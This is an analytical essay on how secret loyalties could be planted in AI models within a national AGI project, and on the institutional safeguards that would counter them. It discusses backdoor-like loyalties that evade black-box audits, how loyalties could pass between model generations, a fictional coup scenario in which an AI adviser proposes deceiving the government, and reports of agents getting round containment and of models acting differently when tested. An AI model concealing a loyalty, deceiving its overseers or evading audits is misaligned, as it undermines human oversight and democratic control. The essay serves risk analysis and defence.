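# Secret Loyalties in a National AGI Project: How They Could Be Instilled and What Would Prevent Them

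## What a secret loyalty is and what a national AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Private companies are the closest to building it, but some politicians, advisers and commentators want a government to take over the work in a national AGI project, a single central programme roughly like the one the United States used to build the atomic bomb. The project would give a small number of officials and managers, its controllers, authority over the training of the country's most capable AI models. One objection is that the controllers could use that authority to give the models a secret loyalty, meaning that the models would work for a leader or a faction while everyone else took them for neutral tools.

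*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has deliberately caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, and has not disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. A case that lacks intent, a principal or concealment is not a secret loyalty. It may be just as worrying, but it calls for different remedies.

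A loyalty is open if it isn't concealed, as when a model obeys the head of an institution because its published specification tells it to. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with this, since people can read the directive and object to it. The distinction between open and secret loyalty is less clear in a classified project. Suppose a secret annex to the specification puts the director's wishes first, and six people have read it. Those six know about the loyalty, but if the auditors have never seen the annex, the model is still secretly loyal under the definition, which seems right.

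A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a fixed trigger sets off. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. With a secret loyalty, as Kwon (2026) points out in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker supplies a goal ("advance X's interests") and leaves the behaviour to the model. This requires much more of the model, which has to represent who X is and what X wants, recognize an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose an action that suits the situation. The two overlap when a password activates the loyalty, because the password works like any backdoor trigger, but the model still decides how to help X.

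Political bias is easy to confuse with loyalty. A model may favour a party's positions because of its training text or its developer's tuning, without serving any principal. A model loyal to a minister will stop defending a policy when the minister drops it, while a model that is only biased will keep defending it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay that sorts hidden motives by their origin and content, gives the example of a principal who cares about animal welfare. A model that values animals for their own sake will happen to please this person, but only a model that promotes animal welfare because the principal wants it is loyal.

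Mere warmth towards someone doesn't fit clearly into either category. Kwon describes an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues prompted a model to love the United Kingdom, filtered every overt reference to the country out of the text it wrote, and trained another model on the result. The second model picked up the sentiment anyway. Kwon sees a large gap between naming Britain as a favourite country and covertly working for its interests. The essay on schemer motivations uses a broader definition, under which a secret loyalty can take the form of undue admiration for the principal or undue trust in the principal's word. The narrower reading is more useful for thinking about a state project, where the fear is that a model will act on its loyalty.

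The remaining category is unintended misalignment. Training sometimes produces goals that no developer chose and that serve no particular person or group, such as a drive for self-preservation. Behaviour that looks like loyalty can also arise by accident. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their paper, xAI acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, though an outsider who saw only the answers could hardly have told the difference.

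Whether a loyalty was planted or arose by accident matters in practice. Someone who plants a loyalty can study the auditors' methods and train the model to pass their audits, but that person also has a career and freedom to lose, so penalties can deter the attempt. The essay on schemer motivations also observes that a model with a strange accidental goal has no one who shares it, while a loyal model shares its goal with a principal who may already have money, staff and legal authority. A principal who runs a government could help the model a great deal.

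### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates, from one narrow trigger to a continuous assessment of every interaction. Action-space breadth is the freedom the model has in serving its principal, from a single action fixed in advance to whatever it judges best. In the hypothetical examples below, the model works in a ministry and its principal is the minister.

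| | One action, fixed in advance | Actions of the model's own choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | A certain code name appears in a programming request, and the model inserts one particular security flaw into the software. | Someone types a password that only the minister knows. For the rest of the session the model ignores its usual limits and helps in any way it can. |
| Continuous assessment | Whenever the model judges that a document would embarrass the minister, on whatever subject, it leaves the minister's name out of its summary. | The model always watches for openings and picks its means. One week it delays an awkward audit; the next it marks down a rival's ally for promotion. |

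The code-name case is a backdoor with a beneficiary, and it is the closest to what researchers have built. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made models at three sizes that favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only query the models mostly failed to find the loyalty. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build the broader variants with current methods.

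*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on protecting AI systems against tampering, treats those broader variants as the most worrying. According to the essay, the published experiments are somewhat encouraging for an attacker, because the trained-in disposition stayed where the researchers had put it and did not cause odd behaviour elsewhere. That is fair evidence about narrow loyalties and sentiment, but weaker evidence about a model that must decide for itself, in situations its trainers never foresaw, what a minister would want and whether it is safe to act.

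### How a frontier model gets its dispositions

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a model's weights as the billions of numbers that make it up and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Engineers don't write these numbers. Training sets them, and they contain no readable line that names whom the model serves. A secret loyalty is hard to detect mainly because an inspector can't read the weights the way they could read the code of ordinary software.

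Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue a text in almost any voice, but has no very settled character. Its knowledge already includes who a country's prominent people are and roughly what they want, and a model would need to know about a particular person to serve them.

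Most of a model's character comes from post-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which means setting it tasks and rewarding the better attempts. The rewards may come from human raters, from automatic checks such as whether a program runs, or from other models that grade answers against a written specification, which some companies call a constitution. In this stage the model learns when to refuse, how candid to be and whose instructions come first. Every commercial model is trained to rank instructions by who gives them, and this is normally benign. But the same methods that teach a model to put its developer's rules above a customer's wishes could, with different documents, examples and grades, teach it to put one official above the law.

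Throughout this process, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at one point in training. Engineers return to an earlier checkpoint when a run fails, or branch several versions off the same one. A laboratory therefore holds many versions of a model at once, and the public sees a few of them.

In deployment, the developer copies a chosen checkpoint onto servers, puts standing instructions (the system prompt) ahead of each conversation, and often adds other models to monitor what goes in and out. Training continues after this point. As the essay on secretly loyal AIs notes, companies release models in stages and keep updating them while people use them. Models also do a growing share of the work on their successors. Kwon identifies several places where a model could influence the next generation: the training data, the design decisions, the weights and checkpoints,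 and the prompts, constitutions and reward processes that shape behaviour. People with authority over a project have easier access to all of these than a model does.

### The idea of a national project in late 2026

A state could set up a national AGI project by founding its own laboratory, taking over existing companies, or directing the work of nominally private companies through contracts. The risk of secret loyalties depends less on the project's legal form than on who decides on training data, staff and access.

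US officials already compare building AGI to building the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes both and thinks the nuclear analogy is steering policy off course, but finds it helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. The heads of AI companies can decide almost alone to release a model, just as a US president can order a nuclear launch alone.

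No government is publicly known to run a project of this kind. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) lists only companies as frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and the others are Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A wholly secret programme would not appear on such a list.

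The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025, is the nearest thing in name to a national AGI project. The Department of Energy leads it, and its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade with the help of AI (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Some of its language sounds like that of an AGI project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 18 newly selected projects, which complete a first-year cohort of 297, as advancing the frontiers of "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". In substance, the mission is a research programme with a shared scientific platform, and it relies on companies. Eleven of them have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson,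 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). More companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits took part in the initial 278 team awards. The mission has not moved the training of the leading general-purpose models into government, but it does bring the state and the AI laboratories closer together, and a later government could build on that.

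The government has meanwhile gained considerable power over the companies without owning them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily share certain new models with federal agencies up to 30 days before other partners get access, as the law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. They became available again on 1 July. Rozenshtein calls the Commerce Department's order the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model, and judges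 the legal theory plausible but the facts unclear. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and waited until July for approval of a broad launch.

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner regards all this as licensing in everything but name. He notes that the administration finished its framework for the voluntary scheme in August but still had not published it in mid-October. These powers apply to a model's release, while a secret loyalty is instilled during training. But officials could use their control over release to influence the model itself. Conner finds it easy to imagine them secretly demanding directives about a model's content as a condition of release. He offers this as a possibility, not as something that has happened, but it means that a state could seek hidden influence over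 a model without a national project.

Outright nationalization also has advocates. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. In May two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, argued for nationalizing parts of the industry; Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, answers that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning government ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes, which senior officials have reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. He mainly argues that political decisions would replace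 competition and experiment, and that free speech would also suffer.

Much of this debate is about ownership, profits and innovation, but the risk of a secret loyalty depends more on who directs the training and whether they can do so in secret. A government that directed training under a secrecy agreement would have everything it needed to instill a secret loyalty, even if it owned no shares. If it instead owned half of OpenAI, it would collect dividends and perhaps choose directors, but might never be involved in a training run.

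### Whom a state's models might serve

The most obvious candidate for principal is the head of government, who may appoint the project's leaders and can dismiss them. The project's director is another candidate, with less public power but much closer access to the training process. An agency could also be the principal. For example, an intelligence service might want models that slant their analysis in favour of its budget and keep its failures out of reports to the legislature. The principal could also be a faction, such as a party's inner circle or a group of officers, whose members might disagree about much else. Foreign governments are candidates too, since they may have agents inside the project.

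The principal need not be the person who does the tampering, or even know about it. An ambitious deputy, for example, could instil a loyalty to the president without being asked. Still, the number of plausible principals is limited. The essay on secretly loyal AIs estimates that there are about 25 high-priority names across hostile states, the US and allied governments, and company leaderships, plus another 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training infrastructure is included. These figures are one author's rough guesses.

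A secret loyalty may also be to an office instead of a person. A model loyal to a particular president would keep serving that person after they lost an election, and its behavior would begin to look strange to the new administration. If the model were loyal to the presidency, it would start serving the winner, who would then have a reason to leave the loyalty in place. This kind of loyalty would also be harder to recognize, because public servants are supposed to follow the officeholder's lawful orders, and the model's readiness to follow unlawful ones would be hidden.

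## How those in charge of training could make models loyal to them

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, argues that someone with authority over the training of AI models could use it to gain control of a country. In its scenario, the head of a leading project replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow orders, and tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next models. Those models do the same to their successors. Eventually the government and the armed forces depend on models that serve one person, and nobody else knows. The paper is chiefly concerned with company executives, but its argument applies at least as well to the director of a national project.

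This scenario requires every step to succeed. If there were five steps, and each had a 70% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones had, the whole scenario would happen about one time in six. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show that a scenario can be unlikely even when each step sounds plausible. A secret loyalty could still do damage if only some of the steps succeeded, for example if a model that never controls a weapon gave bad advice to a minister's rivals.

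### From control of training to models in government

A leader who wants a loyal model first needs access to the training process. Forethought worries most about senior insiders, because they may already have the necessary permissions and can demand any they lack. An executive can say that monitoring slows the work down, and an official can say that national security requires an exception. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson guessed that the people best placed to tamper would be those who do the final training that shapes a model's personality, ideally working with those who test it for hidden goals. Access rules that bind the director as tightly as everyone else would stop leaders from using their rank to get into the training process. Keeping the tests away from the trainers would also help, because they could otherwise train the model to pass them.

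A director who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would otherwise need human engineers, who could refuse, resign or call a journalist. AI systems that did the engineers' work and simply obeyed would remove this obstacle. Forethought gives a mundane example of how a project might end up with such systems. Managers replace senior engineers with AI systems trained to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want the systems to have ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would hurt productivity, and wins. The systems will then plant a secret loyalty if told to, since doing so may break no law. This method would fail if developers trained the systems to refuse such orders, or if someone outside the director's control read the director's instructions to them.

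AI companies have already handed much of their development work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Between February and August 2026, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26%. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and approve large training runs and releases. If a leader gave the AIs an improper order, human colleagues would therefore still be present, but they would see very little of what the AIs did to carry it out.

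Training then has to instil the loyalty reliably and keep it hidden. In April 2025 Forethought judged that doing this unnoticed in a prominent system would be very difficult, because models trained to deceive were easy to expose and the training took a lot of technical work. The best direct evidence since then is Lamerton and Roger's experiment with narrow loyalties in open models from the Qwen-2.5 family. Auditors who questioned the models directly never uncovered the loyalty, even when they knew its broad structure. But the models didn't show the loyalty consistently. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that manual checks of 20 samples per model found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of them, depending on the model. Even before the loyalty training, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time. A loyalty that appears only about half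 the time is harder to find, but it is also of little use to a principal.

There is stronger evidence that a misaligned model can escape detection. In August 2026 Anthropic described a model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations failed to tell it apart from production models. Hacker-Opus was not loyal to anyone, but a secretly loyal model would have to pass the same kind of test.

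The nearest thing to a real case in a widely used model is Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views. If xAI is right that this was unintended, the case is poor evidence about whether a planted loyalty would work. It does show that a company can release a frontier model that defers to one man without telling its users. The behaviour was fairly easy to spot because the model visibly looked up Musk's opinions. It would have been harder to spot if the model had absorbed those opinions in training and did not need to look them up. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a subtler pattern, in which some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. That could come from deliberate tuning or from their training text.

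Next, the loyalty has to reach later models. Dave Banerjee explains in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay from October 2025, that if a model can't pass its loyalty on, the attacker has to tamper with every successor and risks discovery each time. Once a model can pass it on without help, the attacker needn't be involved again. The experiment with a model that loved the United Kingdom showed that a sentiment can pass from one model to another, but a liking is much simpler than a cause that a model has to pursue and conceal. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues list such results as building blocks that researchers have demonstrated separately, but a secret loyalty that combines them remains a projection.

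People who closely examined the training of each new model could interrupt the transfer of a loyalty from one model to the next, though merely signing a form might not be enough. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had a covert assignment to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. If future models learn continuously instead of being replaced by new ones, there may be no transfer to interrupt. Banerjee points out that a loyalty planted in a fairly weak system could stay with it as it became more capable.

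Finally, the loyal models have to be deployed in positions of power. According to Kwon and colleagues, millions of military personnel already use frontier models on classified networks, and the models support targeting, though supporting a decision is far from commanding troops. Forethought expects competition to push armed forces to replace soldiers with autonomous systems. It warns that vetting systems when the military buys them may be too late if the laboratory's internal systems acquired the loyalty long before.

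In the AXRP interview, Davidson was less sure about this last step. He thought a general-purpose model would more likely help design hundreds of specialized systems than fly the drones itself. It would have to make all of those systems controllable while contractors and military security staff checked the designs, which might prove too hard. But he thought a loyal 10% of the forces could be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Using several independent suppliers, or off switches that don't depend on the AI, would make even 10% difficult to achieve.

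### Project Prometheus

Forethought combines these steps in a short fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which brings frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it with very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He now gives orders directly to these systems instead of working with dozens of human teams.

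At this point Reeves is afraid that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, and he is not trying to rule anything. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order. Each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next, and no outside organization can find it because Prometheus is so far ahead. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly serve Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

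The scenario is more convincing about institutions than about technology. A government in a hurry might well give one director sweeping powers, and the director could easily present the loss of human staff as efficiency. Reeves has an openly loyal AI workforce before he instils any secret loyalties, so a ban on AI staff that answer only to the director would have stopped him early. It would also have been easier to enforce than a ban on hidden loyalties, because open loyalties are visible.

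The scenario mostly assumes that the technical steps work: every transfer succeeds, every outside test fails to detect the loyalty, and an army's worth of different machines obeys on the day. Reeves also gets the plan from a system that proposes to deceive the government it works for. Such a system has arguably gone wrong already, and Reeves is badly placed to judge whether it is really serving him.

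### With a head of government as principal

A President who wanted the models' loyalty would have far more legal authority than Reeves, and so less need for secrecy. Davidson said he doesn't normally imagine secret loyalties in this case, because a head of state could just declare it appropriate for government AI to obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

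Such a president would be acting openly, so there would be no secret to discover. The law might not be much of an obstacle either. Davidson thinks the US Constitution clearly aims to limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text rules out a robot army that obeys the commander-in-chief.

A president would have reason to prefer a secret loyalty if the legislature or the courts had insisted on models that follow the law, if the loyalty had to outlast a term in office, or if political opponents relied on the same models and had to keep trusting them. But the President is far removed from the technical work, so someone else would have to instruct the AI researchers and confirm that the loyalty had taken hold. The President might worry more about this person than about journalists. The person could expose the plot, demand favours for keeping quiet, or make the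 models loyal to someone else, and the President would have no independent way to check.

A national project would make it easier for a head of state to get privileged access to the best models. Davidson observed that a head of state would normally have to intervene quite heavily in AI development to get this access, whereas companies have it by default. If the state already runs the project, that intervention has happened. The President can appoint a willing director, and if the AI researchers are obedient, the director may be the only intermediary needed.

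Even so, a president has other options that don't require a hidden loyalty. In another of Forethought's scenarios, only the President and a few officials have access to the most advanced hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks into the army's robots and imposes martial law. In a different scenario, a head of state uses a private AI workforce for political strategy, propaganda and selective lawsuits until nothing can check him. A director has no legal authority over the army and can't campaign for it, so a secret loyalty is much more useful to him than to the President.

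### What a working loyalty would need

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (May 2026), Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty can lead to catastrophe only if it meets conditions of loyalty, concealment and capability at the same time.

The loyalty condition requires that the model understand what the principal wants and that training give it the intended disposition, not a similar one. Banerjee thinks models already understand goals well enough, or soon will. The effects of training are harder to predict. In one experiment, researchers trained models on examples of insecure code that didn't mention values, and the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un's position slightly whenever North Korea comes up. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general,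 and so expose the attack.

He doesn't expect this to stop attackers, because the published experiments went so well, but those experiments involved narrow loyalties and Reeves would need a broad one. The loyalty also has to last through later training and updates, and it could wear off unless the model resists its removal. A model that resists would also be hard for the principal to correct if the first attempt came out slightly wrong.

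Banerjee compares a model concealing a secret loyalty to a sleeper agent permanently wired to a brain scanner, because developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and can deny it private notes or unmonitored channels. He expects developers' advantage to shrink as models improve, and to disappear if models become far more intelligent than people. Pistillo and colleagues describe one way it is already shrinking, which is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

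To meet the capability condition, a model must be able to do something useful for its principal and be deployed where it can do so. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities would be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots and other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first, calls persuasion speculative, and thinks physical control may take a long time.

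Statements that models are too weak to use a secret loyalty or pass it on have quickly become outdated. In October 2025 Banerjee wrote that an attacker would gain nothing from a loyal Claude 4 Opus, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to use the loyalty. He thought that to pass a loyalty on, a model would need at least the skills of a junior software engineer and machine-learning researcher, the ability to complete a project from start to finish, and a good understanding of how people monitored it.

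The engineering on that list no longer looks like much of an obstacle. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. They also report that agents with strong hacking skills have got around restrictions meant to contain them. Anthropic says that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously on any part of the company's AI research that it has measured, so enough people may still be involved to notice something odd. Companies expect to remove the last people from the research process in 2027 or 2028. The robot soldiers that Forethought describes are much further off than the AI researchers.

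### Why the threat may be easier to counter than misalignment

Banerjee considers secret loyalties easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, largely because a person deliberately instills them. The list of likely principals is short, so auditors can test a model for loyalty to each one by name, while nobody can list all the strange goals that training might produce. Removing the culprit also makes the next training run much safer, whereas a faulty training method may produce another misaligned model. And since the culprit has to instruct the AIs doing the research in more or less plain language, defenders could focus on what people ask the AIs to do rather than on everything the AIs do.

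Defenders might also be able to repeat the attack and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely. But an attacker would want some way to confirm that the loyalty had taken hold, and defenders might discover the same check. He also argues that someone who corrupts one laboratory's models has probably not corrupted another's, so models from different laboratories can check each other's work, whereas accidental misalignment could affect all of them at once.

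Most of these advantages assume that the defenders don't work for the attacker, but in a national project they might. A director could control the logs of his own requests, and a president could dismiss the people who ought to investigate. Defenders can repeat an attack only if they have comparable skill and computing power, which outsiders would probably lack, and if there were only one project, they would have no rival's models for comparison. Kwon and colleagues add that an attacker with access to training could corrupt the models that monitor other models. The short list of names would still help auditors, but only those with access to the model. Banerjee's case is persuasive for a company with a rogue engineer, but a state project's charter would have to secure the advantages that the case assumes.

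### Whether a principal would trust such a model

A principal might also hesitate to use a secretly loyal model. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that anyone who succeeds in making a model hide its true loyalty should wonder what else it is hiding, since it might only be pretending to serve the principal while pursuing its own goals. Even a principal who was 95% sure of the model would be accepting a 5% chance of handing power to a model with its own goals, and the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life to lose.

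Davidson wasn't convinced, arguing that a model able to deceive others won't necessarily be inclined to deceive its principal, who may also have private tests that the model has never learned to pass. He also said that companies will probably deploy powerful models despite some risk of misalignment, whether they put that risk at 5% or 0.5%, and he saw no reason why adding a loyalty should raise the risk much. Filan replied that a plotter would have to spread the model faster and more widely than an honest developer would, especially into the military. Davidson accepted that this could make a cautious plotter hesitate.

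Even if the objection is right, it should not reassure the public much. A principal who wrongly trusts the model may still carry out a coup, and Forethought expects that the AI systems could later take power from the winner. Fear of betrayal deters only people who recognize the danger and care about it, and a leader who expects to lose office or a war may care less than most.

Fear of discovery may be a better deterrent. Davidson described a company that trains a secretly loyal model and goes undetected until someone invents a better test five years later and runs it on the stored weights. The plotters would also have to worry about curious employees and records of the training data. He thought that through most of a period of very rapid AI progress, they would probably conclude that they might get caught. But this deterrent only works if the weights and records are kept, and the director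 of a classified project may be the one who decides whether to keep them.

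## Why a single project makes this easier than several independent labs

A plotter's fear of getting caught depends partly on how many capable people outside his control can examine his models. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that a single project could probably install secret loyalties undetected more easily than several competing ones could, because fewer independent actors would have the expertise to expose them. Forethought's April 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups adds three effects. Outside auditors would have much weaker AI than the project they were auditing. There would be no rival models to monitor the project's. And the government would depend on one supplier for all its AI, so one secret loyalty could reach every system it used.

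Centralization here means that only one organization trains frontier models from scratch, because the state has either merged the existing developers or closed all but one. Several companies under strict regulation still count as several projects. Nobody has measured the four effects, since no such project exists. Some of them depend less on the number of projects than on how the state sets those projects up.

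### What disappears along with the rivals

Engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know how frontier training works, and they have a commercial reason to embarrass each other. Hadshar and Davidson think competition can lead companies to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. If the state merged the three companies, most of these engineers would keep their skills but lose their independence, because they would all work for the same director. Academics and foreign engineers would remain outside, but they would have no access to the project's models, and their knowledge would soon be out of date once the project stopped publishing.

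A single project could also leave outside auditors without adequate tools. They will probably need AI to examine AI, and Forethought thinks government centralization could give a project a lead of many years. The project would then know far more than anyone else about planting and finding loyalties. Auditors could borrow the project's own AI, but it might have the same secret loyalty. An internal audit would have this problem too, as well as the director's conflict of interest. A private company that pulled far enough ahead would be just as hard to audit. A national project could narrow the gap by giving auditors its best research models, which Forethought recommends for any developer.

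With only one national project, a ministry could no longer use one company's model to check another's, and it would lose a baseline for judging a model's answers. *Corporate Loyalty* describes a pattern of AI systems playing down their own creators' controversies. That pattern is hard to see without another company's model that gives a fuller account of the same events.

Models from different companies can still share a fault. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories by having them advise a fictional company on investments with upfront costs and later payoffs. After 5,757 trials, it concluded that models favor the personal incentives of the CEO they report to. Nobody planted this disposition, so it isn't a secret loyalty. But a model that sides with its supervisor would be a poor check on a minister who supervises it, and buying a second model from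 another company might not help.

Reliance on one supplier also affects how much damage an undiscovered loyalty can do. Forethought wants several providers of military AI, so that subverting any one of them wouldn't be enough for a coup. But if all the providers use AI from the same project to design their systems, that project might still subvert everything they make.

### How much extra investigators would help

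A secret loyalty is more likely to be found when more teams examine the model independently. If each of n teams has probability d of finding it, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. If d is 20%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of detection rises from 20% with one team to 36% with two and 59% with four.

Real teams would not be fully independent. They read the same papers, use similar tools and may all overlook the same kind of loyalty. Suppose that a share b of loyalties is invisible to every team. To isolate the effect of this overlap, hold each team's overall success rate, d, at 20%, so that each must do better on the remaining loyalties. The chance that at least one of n teams discovers a loyalty is then (1 − b) × [1 − (1 − d/(1 − b))^n].

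| Share of loyalties that no team can find | One team | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| Half | 20% | 44% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 25% |
| Four fifths | 20% | 20% |

Several teams keep much of their advantage over one if they share a moderate blind spot, but they lose nearly all of it if the blind spot is large. Adding more teams doesn't solve this, because even a hundred can't find a secret loyalty that none of their methods can detect. A team with an unfamiliar method could be worth more than several that repeat the usual tests.

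Auditors' access to a model matters at least as much as the number of teams auditing it. Competitors can usually only query each other's models, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes an experiment in which auditors with only that access mostly failed. If a developer's own team has a 20% chance of finding a loyalty and each of three rivals has a 2% chance, together they find it about 25% of the time, which is hardly better than the developer alone. Four teams with full access inside a national project could do far better if the director couldn't pick their members or bury their findings. Hadshar and Davidson's argument from expertise is therefore strongest where outsiders can do more than send a model questions.

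### Why more labs also means more targets

Several labs also give an attacker several chances. If each lab independently has a 5% chance of producing a secretly loyal model, the chance that at least one of four does so is about 19% (1 − 0.95^4). On this measure alone, four labs look much worse than a single project with the same 5% chance.

However, each of the four companies would supply only part of the government's AI. The table below combines the two calculations, assuming that each company supplies a quarter of that AI and that four independent teams examine every company's models, while one team examines the national project's. Each team again has a 20% chance of finding a secret loyalty, regardless of what the others miss.

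| | One project | Four companies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer's models have a secret loyalty | 5% | 19% |
| At least one loyalty exists and stays hidden | 4% | 8% |
| Hidden loyalties affect at least half of the government's AI | 4% | 0.25% |

Even with better detection, four companies are more likely than one project to leave a hidden loyalty somewhere in government, but far less likely to leave one in most of it. The lower risk of a widespread loyalty doesn't depend much on good auditing. If the rivals can only query each other's models, and so discover a hidden loyalty 25% of the time, the chance that four companies leave one somewhere in government is 14%, and the chance that they leave one in most of it is 0.8%. The latter is still only a fifth of the single project's figure.

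Which row matters most depends on what a plotter could do with a quarter of the government's AI. Davidson guesses that a loyal tenth of the armed forces might suffice if the rest were built to do nothing in a crisis. In that case the second row matters most, and four companies would be worse than one. If the other companies' systems would notice the plot or resist it, the third row is a better guide. Forethought observes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Having several suppliers is therefore much more valuable if the unaffected systems can intervene.

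The calculation also assumes that the four companies are independent targets, which is doubtful when the attacker is a state. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will gain covert insider access to frontier AI companies. An intelligence service that has recruited someone at one company may well have recruited people at the others. A president could press all four companies for the same hidden change, though four sets of managers and engineers would then know about it. The assumption of independence is most plausible for a principal such as an ambitious executive, who has authority within only one company.

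There is also little reason to think that the 5% figure would be the same for a single national project as for several independent labs. The national project would be a bigger prize, so more people might try to corrupt it, but it might also be better guarded.

### What centralization could improve

The case that a national project would be better guarded than several labs is fairly strong. It would probably have access to the government's best security, and a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail. Hadshar and Davidson think its weights would be harder to steal than a private company's. But they also expect it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and point out that a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect. They are unsure whether theft would become less likely overall. The government could instead provide or require strong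 security at several companies.

Their discussion is about stealing weights, but many of the same defences would hinder a foreign agency trying to alter a model. They would do little to stop the project's own controllers, who would already be inside them. The secrecy that comes with better security could also create new problems.

A national project might also reduce racing. Companies that fear falling behind have less time for checks against tampering, and a manager who wants fewer checks can blame the competition. With no domestic rival, a project could be slower and more careful. Its teams might still race each other, though, and regulation might slow several companies down without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest there could be a race to the top, in which companies compete to have the safer product, if customers want safety and can recognize it.

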